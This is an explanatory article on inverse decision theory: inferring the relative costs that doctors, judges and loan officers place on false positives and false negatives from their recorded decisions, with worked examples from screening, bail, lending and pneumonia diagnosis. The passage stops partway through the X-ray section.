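# Inferring How Doctors, Judges and Loan Officers Weigh Errors from Their Recorded Decisions

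## How a decision can reveal the cost of an error

Doctors, judges and loan officers often have to decide yes or no before they know the fact the decision depends on. A doctor decides whether to treat a patient before being sure the patient has the disease. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail without knowing whether the defendant would come back to court, and a loan officer approves or rejects applicants without knowing who will repay. Each of them can make two kinds of mistake, which are seldom equally bad. People rarely write down how much worse they judge one to be than the other.

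Researchers in medicine, economics and computer science have tried to infer how decision-makers weigh errors from the decisions they make. Inverse decision theory finds the costs of errors that would make those decisions the best ones, whereas ordinary decision theory starts from the costs and works out the best decision. The costs matter to anyone building software for such decisions, because a program trained to imitate past decisions also reproduces the way the decision-makers weighed errors.

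A false positive is acting on a problem that is not there, and a false negative is failing to act on a real one. In bail and lending the "problem" is a future event and "acting" means detaining or refusing, which takes some getting used to:

| | Acting means | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | treating | treating a healthy patient | missing a disease |
| Bail | detaining | detaining a defendant who would have appeared in court | releasing a defendant who then fails to appear |
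| Lending | refusing | refusing a borrower who would have repaid | lending to someone who defaults |

Some writers on lending code approval as the positive decision, which swaps the labels "false positive" and "false negative." Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check first which decision each paper codes as positive.

### From costs to a threshold

A doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease, which gives four possible outcomes. Two of them are correct decisions, and we set their cost at zero. The cost of a false positive, C_FP, is then how much worse it is to treat a healthy patient than to leave that patient untreated. The cost of a false negative, C_FN, is how much worse it is to leave a sick patient untreated than to treat that patient.

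Now let p be the probability of disease. Treatment is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding off is a mistake only if the patient is sick, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Treating is the cheaper choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, or, rearranged, p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Dividing its numerator and denominator by C_FP gives 1 / (1 + cost ratio), where the cost ratio, C_FN / C_FP, is how many times more heavily the decision maker weighs a false negative than a false positive. The ratio has no units, so the doctor can count in money or in years of life, as long as both errors are on the same scale.

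The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into clinical medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) presents the original version, which gives each of the four outcomes a utility, a number for how good it is. The net benefit of treatment, B, is the utility of treating a sick patient minus the utility of not treating that patient. The net harm, H, is the utility of not treating a healthy patient minus the utility of treating that patient. The threshold is 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the cost of a false negative and H is the cost of a false positive.

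A team at Facebook worked through an invented example with chemotherapy. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, suppose that an untreated cancer is four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, and that the doctor can sort patients into four risk groups but cannot tell them apart within a group:

| Probability of cancer | Patients | Cost of treating the group (false positives × 1) | Cost of not treating it (false negatives × 4) |
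|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 17% (1 in 6) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 25% | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 20 |

The doctor does best to treat the two riskiest groups, as the formula implies, because a cost ratio of 4 puts the threshold at 20 per cent. The number of patients in each group does not affect the threshold. If a hospital with mostly low-risk patients and one with mostly high-risk patients weigh the errors alike, they should use the same threshold, though they will treat very different shares of their patients.

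Thresholds can sit almost anywhere. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which can kill quickly and which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, with chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, where they want to be nearly certain. (The Facebook team's 20 per cent was for illustration.)

### From a threshold back to costs

Pauker and Kassirer meant their model as advice. Using it to explain what doctors actually do is a further step, one that *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* takes openly for the decision to refer a patient. With the formula turned around, the arithmetic is short:

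cost ratio = (1 − p) / p, where p is the threshold.

A doctor who treats whenever the chance of disease is at least 10 per cent has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, and so acts as if one missed case were as bad as nine needless treatments. A threshold of 50 per cent gives a ratio of 1. The ratio is more sensitive to measurement error when the threshold is low. A threshold of 2 per cent gives 49 and a threshold of 1 per cent gives 99, so mistaking 2 per cent for 1 per cent roughly doubles the ratio.

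Economists would call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose. In its simplest form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, a person reveals that X is at least as good as Y by choosing X when Y was also available. The doctor who treats at a 10 per cent chance of disease chooses a 90 per cent chance of a needless treatment over a 10 per cent chance of a missed case. Those two risks are equally bad if a missed case is 9 times as bad as a needless treatment.

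Real cases fall into groups with gaps between their risk levels, though, so decisions may only narrow the ratio to a range. Bakalar and colleagues imagine a clinic that treats women in the two riskiest groups (1 in 4 and up) and men in the three riskiest (1 in 6 and up). No woman's risk falls between 1 in 6 and 1 in 4, so the threshold for women could lie anywhere in that range, and any ratio from 3 to 5 fits. If the next group of men down has a risk of 1 in 10, any ratio from 5 to 9 fits the men. A ratio of 5 just fits both, so the clinic may be applying the same standard to men and women, even though reading the threshold off the least risky group treated gives 3 for women and 5 for men.

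The inference is harder when the doctor can also order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's sequel, describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and tests first in between. Both thresholds depend partly on the test's reliability and risks, so a doctor who starts ordering scans at a 10 per cent probability of disease has not shown that they consider missed disease nine times as bad as needless treatment.

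### Whose probability, and of what?

In the example of the doctor who treats from 10 per cent upward, the 10 per cent is the analyst's estimate of the risk, perhaps the share of similar patients who turned out to have the disease. The doctor, however, acted on their own belief about the risk. If the doctor believes that those patients have a 20 per cent risk, the doctor's own threshold is 20 per cent, and the ratio it implies is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

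A doctor who judges risk correctly and considers a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment will treat exactly the same patients as a doctor who overestimates the risk in this way and considers a missed case four times as bad. Doctors who weighed the two errors equally would also treat these patients if they believed that half of them were ill. An analyst who is free to assume any belief can therefore fit almost any ratio to the same decisions.

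Economists have long known that different combinations of aims and beliefs can lead to the same choice. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski invents six proposers by combining two sets of aims, one selfish and one fair-minded, with three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, and two of those four care only about their own money.

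Researchers usually get around this problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Manski finds this assumption generally implausible, because a person trying to learn the true probabilities faces the same incomplete data and problems of inference as the economist studying that person. He proposes asking people for their probabilities instead. That should help with doctors too, if they can separate how likely a disease is from how bad it would be to miss it. A worried doctor may overstate the risk because missing the disease would be terrible.

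Watching how someone bets doesn't always reveal how likely they think an outcome is. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) describes a woman whose paralysed husband may recover. Money is worth more to her if he does, because they could spend it together, so her willingness to bet on his recovery depends both on how likely she thinks it is and on how much she would value the winnings. No set of ordinary bets on his recovery can separate the two. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice faces this difficulty, conceded in a letter that "the problem is serious". Tsakas lists medical decisions and legal judgments among the other settings where it arises.

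Tsakas does offer a solution. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving a trial drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which one he got. So if she bets on drug or placebo, separately for the case where he recovers and the case where he doesn't, her bets reveal the odds she actually believes. A researcher can then use those odds to calculate her belief about his recovery. Someone designing a new study could use this method, but old case files contain no such bets.

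An analyst also needs to know which event p refers to. Suppose a blood thinner harms 2 in 100 of the people who take it and prevents 80 per cent of dangerous clots, and that 25 in 100 people with the underlying disease will have such a clot if untreated. Suppose also that a clot and a treatment harm are equally bad. Per 100 people with the disease, the drug prevents 20 clots and causes 2 harms, a net benefit of 18. Per 100 people without it, the drug only causes 2 harms. The ratio of net benefit to harm is therefore 9, and the threshold is a 10 per cent probability of disease. But clinicians often think in terms of the risk of the clot itself, and on that scale the threshold is 2.5 per cent (2 per cent divided by 0.8). An analyst who mistook that 2.5 per cent for a probability of disease would report a ratio of 39. Djulbegovic and colleagues, whose formulas these are, suspect that such mix-ups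 explain part of the gap between the thresholds in textbooks and those in practice.

### Private information and skill

The person deciding may know things that are not in the file. Suppose two defendants have records that each suggest a 20 per cent risk of failing to appear. In court, the judge learns that the first has a family and an employer waiting, and lowers his estimate of that risk to 5 per cent. The second is evasive about where he lives, and the judge raises his estimate to 35 per cent. If the judge detains anyone whose risk is above 25 per cent (a cost ratio of 3), he releases the first and detains the second. An analyst who has only the files sees the judge treat two apparently identical defendants differently, and might conclude that he is inconsistent or prejudiced, or that he has no threshold.

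Differences in skill can also make doctors with the same cost ratio appear to weigh errors differently. Suppose two doctors both have a cost ratio of 9 and each see 100 patients, 20 of them ill. The first can sort the patients into 50 with a 38 per cent risk of illness and 50 with a 2 per cent risk. This doctor treats only the higher-risk group, making 31 false positives and 1 false negative. The second can't tell the patients apart and assigns everyone a 20 per cent risk. That is above the 10 per cent treatment threshold, so this doctor treats everyone, making 80 false positives and no false negatives. From the counts alone, the second doctor seems to weigh a missed case far more heavily than the first.

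The bias can go in either direction. If only 5 of the 100 patients were ill, the unskilled doctor would treat nobody and seem not to mind missed cases at all. Psychologists developed signal detection theory to estimate skill and threshold separately, but using it requires knowing which cases really had the problem. Economists have tried to separate the two for radiologists reading chest X-rays.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

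Often the truth about a case becomes known only if the decision went one way. When a judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether he returns. A detained defendant will almost certainly appear because the jail brings him to court, so his appearance doesn't show whether he would have returned if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where a "label" is the recorded outcome that a prediction model learns from.

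Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released fail to appear. Those 12 are false negatives. We can't tell from the records how many of the 40 detained defendants would have appeared, so the number of false positives could be anywhere from 0 to 40. If the judge had released all 100, the failure rate could have been anywhere from 12 to 52 per cent.

In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) describe five ways to handle the missing outcomes of detained defendants. An analyst can assume that all of them would have appeared in court, assume that none would have, exclude them, give more weight to released defendants whose recorded features made release unlikely, or use the outcomes of the most similar released defendants. Each option has a sensible motive but rests on an assumption that cannot be checked against the data.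 The last two also require the file to contain everything relevant. If judges detain people partly for reasons they never record, a detained defendant and a released one with matching records differ in ways the file does not show. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats missing outcomes combined with private information as the harder version of the problem.

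Lending records have the same gap. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. If the model would have refused someone whom a loan officer had approved, the company could check the repayment record to see which of them was right. If the model would have approved someone whom the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check. D'Amour adds that approving someone who defaults (a false negative) costs the lender money, whereas refusing someone who would have repaid (a false positive) mostly hurts the applicant. The lender's records therefore include its own losses but not the applicants'. In medicine, outcomes can be missing whether or not the doctor acts. A doctor who doesn't order a test gets no result, and when a treated patient recovers, it may never become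 clear whether the patient was ill.

According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on such records estimates how likely an outcome is among the people a human has already selected, which can differ a good deal from how likely it is among everyone the human considered.

### The average case and the marginal case

A cost ratio comes from the marginal case, the one at the threshold that could have gone either way. But records readily provide an average over all the cases decided the same way, and it's tempting to use that instead.

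Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, imagine a bank that lends to anyone at least 50 per cent likely to repay, so its cost ratio is 1 for both groups of applicants. Because the two groups have different spreads of risk above the cut-off, 71 per cent of borrowers in one group repay and 64 per cent in the other. Mistaking the corresponding default rates, 29 and 36 per cent, for the bank's thresholds would give cost ratios of about 2.4 and 1.8, when both should be 1. Under the outcome test for discrimination, which the economist Gary Becker proposed, a higher repayment rate in one group means that the bank holds that group to a higher standard. The test would wrongly indicate discrimination here, because the bank applies the same standard to both groups.

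The error can be much larger. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which police officers search any driver who is at least 10 per cent likely to be carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying it, and Black drivers either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. Searches therefore succeed 75 per cent of the time for White drivers and 50 per cent for Black drivers. The officers' rule implies that missing contraband is 9 times as bad as searching an innocent driver, whichever group the driver belongs to. Mistaking the success rates for thresholds would give ratios of one third for White drivers and 1 for Black drivers. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) gives a medical example in which everyone faces the same 10 per cent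 threshold for a test, but the share of positive results still differs between groups.

Averages can even suggest that the wrong group faces the lower threshold. In another of Simoiu and colleagues' examples, officers search 71 per cent of red drivers and 64 per cent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 per cent of the searches of red drivers and 44 per cent of those of blue drivers. These figures are consistent with thresholds of 30 per cent for red drivers and 35 per cent for blue. They are equally consistent with thresholds of 30 per cent for red drivers and 25 per cent for blue, if blue drivers are easier to sort into innocent and guilty.

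If a risk score exists, an analyst could isolate the marginal decisions by looking only at cases near the threshold. Bakalar and colleagues point out that this can mislead when low scores are far more common than high ones, because most cases in the window then fall below the threshold. They correct for this by fitting a weighted regression line. Simoiu and colleagues instead use a statistical model to estimate the thresholds and the distribution of risks together, so their estimates depend on the model's assumptions about the shape of that distribution.

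Another method compares decision makers. Suppose a court assigns cases in rotation, so that two judges get defendants who are alike on average, which researchers call quasi-random assignment. Of every 100 defendants, the lenient judge releases 80, of whom 12 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 8 fail to appear. The ten extra releases account for the four extra failures, so defendants at the margin fail to appear about 40 per cent of the time, which implies a cost ratio of about 1.5. Using the lenient judge's average failure rate of 15 per cent would have given a ratio of almost 6. Gaebler and Goel call the approach statistically compelling, but it works only where assignment is plausibly as good as random and the analyst knows who made each decision. It also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases, which may be false if the judges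 differ in skill. Finally, it assumes that the judge affects a defendant's conduct only through the release decision, which economists call the exclusion restriction.

### Weights people act on, state and endorse

Suppose an analyst solves all these problems and correctly finds that the doctor's ratio is 9. This is the doctor's revealed weight, the one the doctor acts on. If asked directly, the same doctor might give a stated weight of 20, meaning that a missed case is 20 times as bad as a needless treatment. After seeing that treating at a 10 per cent chance of disease means treating nine healthy people for each sick person helped, the doctor might settle on an endorsed weight of 5, the figure to defend to a colleague or a patient. The analyst can infer only the revealed weight from the records.

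Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, similarly distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which reflect a person's actual interests. Their evidence comes from savings and investment, but some of the conditions they say make the two differ, such as passive choice, complexity and limited personal experience, would be familiar on a hospital ward. A doctor who accepts the ordering software's defaults has made a choice in some sense, but it would be odd to infer a considered view about missed disease from it. Bakalar and colleagues likewise allow that the trade-offs they infer from a system's decisions may have come from rules of thumb, inertia or mistakes.

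The weight may not be the doctor's own, either. In the blood-thinner example, a patient who counts the drug's harms as twice as bad as a clot should accept treatment only if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent, which lowers the implied ratio from 9 to 4. If the doctor follows the patient's wishes, the file will show that the doctor declined to treat at 15 per cent, but not that the patient asked for this.

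## Cervical cancer screening: from an accepted protocol to the losses it implies

Inverse decision theory got its name from work on screening for cervical precancer, abnormal cells that can turn into cancer. In the early 2000s the standard protocol had three stages. A woman first had a Pap smear, in which a laboratory examines cells taken from the cervix. If the smear was positive, a doctor inspected the cervix under magnification (a colposcopy). If that was also positive, the doctor took a small tissue sample (a biopsy) and treated the woman only if it confirmed the disease.

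Working out the best screening protocol usually requires priors (how common the disease is before any test), likelihoods (how often each test comes back positive in women with and without the disease) and losses. A group of statisticians and physicians in Texas could get the priors and likelihoods from data. The losses were harder to determine because they had to cover both money and what happens to the patient. So the group assumed that doctors were already following the best protocol and asked what losses would make it the best. They presented the idea at a conference in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2004) and published it in a statistics journal as *Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006).

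### Working backwards through the protocol

The researchers took the accuracy of each test from the literature and from a sample of 624 women. They could then write the expected loss of any strategy as a sum in which the individual losses are unknowns. If the protocol is optimal, its expected loss can't be larger than that of any other strategy, so each comparison gives one inequality in the unknown losses.

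In an invented example, 1,000 women have a positive Pap smear, and 120 of them have a lesion that needs treatment. Colposcopy is positive for 100 of those 120 and for 250 of the other 880. For simplicity, suppose that colposcopy itself causes no loss and that biopsy is never wrong. Let one biopsy count as a loss of 1, one needless treatment as F and one missed lesion as M.

| Strategy after a positive Pap smear | Biopsies | Needless treatments | Missed lesions | The protocol is better if |
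|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol: biopsy women with a positive colposcopy | 350 | 0 | 20 | |
| Treat women with a positive colposcopy, no biopsy | 0 | 250 | 20 | F > 1.4 |
| Biopsy everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | M < 32.5 |
| Do nothing more | 0 | 0 | 120 | M > 3.5 |

Biopsying everyone, for instance, takes 650 more biopsies than the protocol and finds 20 more lesions, so it is worth doing only if a missed lesion is at least as bad as 32.5 biopsies. Anyone who prefers the protocol to all three rivals must think that a needless treatment is worse than 1.4 biopsies and that a missed lesion is between 3.5 and 32.5 times as bad as a biopsy. The ratio of the loss from a missed lesion to the loss from a needless treatment, M/F, is therefore at most about 23 (32.5 divided by 1.4). It has no useful lower limit, because the table sets no upper limit on F.

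The invented numbers in the table were chosen to reproduce the 1.4, which is a real result from Swartz and colleagues. They found that treating straight after a positive colposcopy is better than following the protocol when the net loss from treating a healthy woman is less than 1.4 times the added cost of a biopsy. They then used linear programming, a standard way of finding the extreme values that a set of linear inequalities allows, to bound what clinicians call the C/B ratio. This ratio is the net cost of treating a healthy person divided by the net benefit of treating a sick one, which is the inverse of the cost ratio. It was at least 0.0862, so a missed lesion is at most about 11.6 times as bad as a needless treatment, and the treatment threshold is at least about 8 per cent.

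They concluded that the ratio was higher than in earlier reports, and that the protocol's benefit was high relative to its cost. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the bound alone, which sets a maximum for the benefit of 11.6 times the cost but no minimum.

Still, even a one-sided bound improved on what researchers had been using. For *A comparison of C/B ratios from studies using receiver operating characteristic curve*, Cantor, Sun and colleagues (1999) had searched the medical literature for such ratios and found only two studies that calculated one. Another 11 relied on an educated guess. The values ran from 0.0025 for tuberculosis screening (a cost ratio of 400) to 2.7 for filling decayed teeth (a cost ratio of 0.37). For conditions that directly threaten life but can be cured, C/B was below 0.05 (a cost ratio above 20). A cap of 11.6 puts cervical precancer below those conditions,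 which seems plausible for something that is not yet cancer.

### Why the answer is a region

The method gives a range of losses because a protocol consists of a few yes-or-no instructions. If M rises from 10 to 11 in the example, the protocol still beats all three rivals, so we can't tell which value is right from seeing doctors follow it. The tests also sort women into only a few risk groups. The risk of a lesion is 29 per cent after a positive colposcopy and 3 per cent after a negative one, and no group falls in between. The imagined clinic with different risk groups for men and women had the same kind of gap.

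Data on more women would locate the edges of the region more exactly, since the edges depend on estimated test accuracies, but the gap between them would remain. The Texas group handled the uncertainty in the estimates with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible accuracies and therefore of plausible edges.

In 2006 Swartz and colleagues compared the protocol with an alternative that others had proposed, and found evidence in the protocol's favour. But in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007), the same five researchers concluded that the protocol was probably not optimal and that doctors would do better to biopsy every woman with a positive Pap smear. A protocol can pass one comparison and fail another because each rival strategy adds an inequality, which can shrink the region of losses consistent with the protocol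 but never enlarge it.

Davies and colleagues describe two uses for the method. If the protocol is optimal, we can use the region to learn about the losses. If it isn't, the region shows what someone would have to believe to defend it, and people can judge whether those beliefs are reasonable. In the invented example, a defender of the protocol has to believe that missing a lesion is less bad than 32.5 biopsies, and a doctor who thinks it is as bad as 100 biopsies should biopsy everyone.

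However, an analyst who infers losses from the protocol must assume that it is optimal, so those losses can't then be used to judge it. Judging it requires some independent idea of which losses are reasonable. If Davies and colleagues are right, the cap of 11.6 is no longer justified, because the 2004 calculation assumed that the protocol was optimal. Even a valid cap would describe how the people who set the standard of care weigh the errors, and the doctor applying it may weigh them differently.

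### Narrowing the range to one number

Individual decisions can reveal more than a protocol about how doctors weigh errors, because patients' risks vary more finely than three test results do. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) quantifies how much more, in the first statistical analysis of inverse decision theory. Its running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

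They first show that the four possible outcomes, each with its own cost, come down to a single number, c. Suppose that leaving a healthy patient alone costs 0, treating a healthy patient costs 10, treating a heart attack costs 20 (it is a bad outcome even when the doctor gets it right) and missing one costs 110. The doctor can't do anything about the 20, which every heart attack patient incurs at the least. What the decision affects is the extra 10 for a false positive and the extra 90 for a false negative. Then

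c = 10 / (10 + 90) = 0.1.

This is the decision threshold again, and it corresponds to a cost ratio of 9.

To estimate c, the analyst orders the patients by risk and looks for the point where the doctor starts to treat. If the doctor sends home patients with risks of 2, 5 and 8 per cent and treats patients with risks of 12, 20 and 60 per cent, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12, and the cost ratio between 7.3 and 11.5. Only the patients at 8 and 12 per cent determine these bounds.

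How many decisions does it take to get that close? Let ε be the error the analyst will accept in c, and δ the acceptable chance of missing that target. Let p_c measure how densely patients cluster around the threshold, so that about p_c × ε of all patients fall within ε above it and as many within ε below. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the following number of decisions is enough:

m = ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε).

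The analyst needs to see at least one patient just above the threshold and one just below, so the proof bounds the chance of missing either. The chance that all m patients miss the upper window is at most e^(−m × p_c × ε), which is δ/2 for the m given above. The lower window adds another δ/2, so the total chance of failure is at most δ.

With risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1. For an error of at most 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives ln(40)/0.02, or 185 decisions. If only a tenth as many patients fall near the threshold, it takes 1,845. Low thresholds also require more decisions, because the error has to be smaller. An error of 0.02 is useless when c is 0.01, and cutting it to 0.002 multiplies the number of decisions by ten, unless patients are concentrated at low risks.

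Laidlaw and Russell also prove a lower bound on the number of decisions any method needs. It depends on p_c and ε in the same way, so a better method could reduce the number only by a constant factor. In the example with 185 decisions, the lower bound is about 14. With fewer than that, any method will miss the target more than 5 per cent of the time in at least some situations.

### Why uncertain cases reveal more than clear ones

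The proof of the lower bound uses two decision makers, one with a threshold slightly below 50 per cent and one with a threshold slightly above. Nearly all their cases are certain one way or the other, and they disagree only about the few that fall between the two thresholds. Until one of those few appears, their records are identical, so no method can distinguish the two decision makers.

If there are no cases in the middle, the analyst can't infer c, no matter how many decisions they collect. Suppose a doctor's patients are all either certainly having a heart attack or certainly not. Whatever the doctor's cost ratio, they will treat everyone in the first group and no one in the second. The paper's examples are a traveller who may have a dangerous disease and a defendant on trial. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision doesn't reveal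 how someone weighs public health against freedom of movement. People would disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test result. Similarly, a juror's verdict reveals little about how they weigh convicting the innocent against freeing the guilty when there is a confession backed by irrefutable evidence, but a good deal when the evidence is circumstantial.

Researchers had not expected uncertainty to help. Many of them work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from sequences of actions, such as a course of treatment in intensive care, and there uncertainty had seemed like one more complication. But uncertainty helps only if some patients' risks are near the doctor's threshold. Decisions about a thousand patients at 50 per cent risk can't distinguish a doctor with a threshold of 10 per cent from one with a threshold of 20, even though those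 patients' outcomes are as uncertain as possible. The cervical protocol has the same problem, because it has one risk group at 3 per cent, another at 29 and nobody near the threshold.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows each patient's true risk given everything the doctor saw. Laidlaw and Russell concede that analysts rarely know the underlying probabilities in practice, and leave estimating them to other methods. This is a big omission, given private information and selective labels. They also suggest detecting discrimination by estimating c separately for, say, insured and uninsured patients and comparing the results. This avoids the problems of comparing average outcomes, but only if the risks are known. Simoiu and colleagues developed their threshold tests largely because the risks usually aren't known.

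### Doctors who use the evidence badly

So far the doctor has been making the best possible use of the evidence. Laidlaw and Russell relax this in two ways.

In the first case, the doctor uses only part of the evidence and the analyst knows which part. Suppose the doctor looks at blood pressure and heart rate but ignores the electrocardiogram (ECG). Among patients with one set of readings, the ECG would put half at a risk of 2 per cent and half at 40 per cent. The doctor can't tell the two halves apart, sees an average risk of 21 per cent and treats them all. Among patients with another set of readings, the ECG would put half at 1 per cent and half at 15 per cent, so the doctor sees an average risk of 8 per cent and treats none of them. An analyst using the full file sees a doctor who treats some patients at 2 per cent but not others at 15 per cent, which fits no threshold. An analyst who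 recalculates the risks from blood pressure and heart rate alone finds a threshold between 8 and 21 per cent, and so a cost ratio between 3.8 and 11.5. The formula for the number of decisions stays the same, with the recalculated risks in place of the full ones.

In the second case, the analyst doesn't know what the doctor is ignoring. The doctor might be using any subset of the file, or giving some findings too much weight and others too little. The analyst now has to work out the doctor's habits and c together, which takes more data. Halving the error requires roughly four times as many decisions, rather than twice as many. It also requires a technical condition, which is roughly that if some other way of reading the file nearly reproduces the doctor's decisions, it must also nearly reproduce the decisions the same doctor would make with a slightly different c. Otherwise a wrong account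 of the doctor's habits could fit the decisions by coincidence and give the wrong c.

The kind of imperfection in the doctor's decisions matters more than the amount. If the analyst assumes only that the doctor's expected loss is close to the minimum, without specifying how the doctor falls short of it, even unlimited data isn't enough to determine c.

### Values or mistakes?

That last result is a mild case of a more general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes any biases. They show that any values are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what the person values.

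A doctor who treats patients at a risk of 10 per cent or more may want to avoid errors, consider a missed case nine times as bad as a needless treatment, and decide well. The doctor may instead want to cause errors, weigh them the same way, and consistently choose the option that least serves that aim. Or the doctor may want nothing and act out of habit. All three accounts predict the same decision for every patient, so observing more decisions can't show which is correct.

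Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. By that measure, the first account is no simpler than the others, so simplicity is not a reason to prefer it. Reversing both the values and the planner takes hardly any extra code, so the malevolent bungler is about as simple as the competent doctor. The creature of habit is among the simplest accounts. They also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person would be longer than these absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

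Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people dismiss the malevolent bungler because of assumptions they already hold, not because they learned to from observation. People largely share these assumptions, which are about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions and think that a fairly small set might be enough.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), an earlier paper, shows what writing down such assumptions involves. It describes a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and weakness for temptation together. In one test, a simulated character chooses a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that allows only for random slips infers that the character prefers doughnuts. The program also allows for people who set out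 for the café and give in to temptation on the way. It puts the probability that the character prefers the café at 0.59, which is only slightly better than even but reverses the simpler model's conclusion. When the researchers showed 120 people similar journeys, the explanations they rated highest also involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The program can reach such conclusions because its designers specified which weaknesses to consider.

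Laidlaw and Russell avoid the impossibility result in the same way, by restricting the planner. They assume the doctor chooses the rule with the lowest expected loss from a set of rules that the analyst can specify, or at least from one of several such sets. They also assume that a right decision is always better than a wrong one, which rules out a doctor who wants to cause errors.

The method relies mainly on the first assumption, which is also the easier one to doubt. Doctors in this theory may ignore the ECG or give it too much weight, but they must then set the best threshold for the evidence they do use. The doctor who mistakes a 10 per cent risk for 20 per cent sets the wrong threshold, and the method would report a cost ratio of 9 instead of 4. If 9 is a permissible ratio, tests for prediction mistakes, which economists have run on bail judges, would also miss the error, because a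 ratio of 9 accounts for every decision the doctor made.

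## Pneumonia on chest X-rays: separating radiologists' skill from their weights

Laidlaw and Russell's method requires the analyst to know how risky each case looked to the doctor, but the file for an X-ray seldom shows this. Two radiologists can look at the same faint patch on a lung, and one may see pneumonia where the other sees a harmless shadow. A radiologist who sends the patient home may be less worried about missing pneumonia or worse at spotting it.

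Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) set out to separate these two explanations in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2022. Earlier models of doctors' decisions had usually let only one of them vary. Some assumed equal skill. According to Chan and colleagues, Currie and Macleod's *Diagnosing Expertise* (2017) let skill vary but assumed that doctors had the same preferences.

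### What the records contain

The study starts from 5.5 million chest X-rays taken between 1999 and 2015 in the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the US military. After dropping repeat X-rays and radiologists with few cases, Chan and colleagues were left with about 4.7 million X-rays, 3,199 radiologists and 104 sites.

The study counts a patient as diagnosed if the record shows a pneumonia diagnosis within 12 hours of the X-ray order. Of these patients, 93 per cent got a suitable antibiotic within five days, so a diagnosis almost always means treatment. The study counts a patient as missed if nobody diagnosed pneumonia at the first visit but someone did within the next ten days. The data don't show false positives, which is another instance of the selective labels problem. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is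 often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

The data are useful because each X-ray generally goes to whichever radiologist is on call. If that assignment is as good as random at a given site and time, every radiologist there sees the same mix of patients. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 recorded characteristics of the patients and the X-ray orders. These predict very well whether a patient is diagnosed with pneumonia, but only weakly whether the patient's radiologist diagnoses it often. Because some imbalance remained, they repeated the main analysis at 44 sites where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists. The other characteristics were close to balanced there too.

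The emergency physician who ordered the X-ray makes the diagnosis in consultation with the radiologist, so the study measures the radiologist's influence on a joint decision.

### Skill as a curve, weights as a point on it

A radiologist can catch more pneumonia by diagnosing it on fainter signs, but this also produces more false positives. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients diagnosed) on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate (the share of sick patients diagnosed) on the vertical axis.

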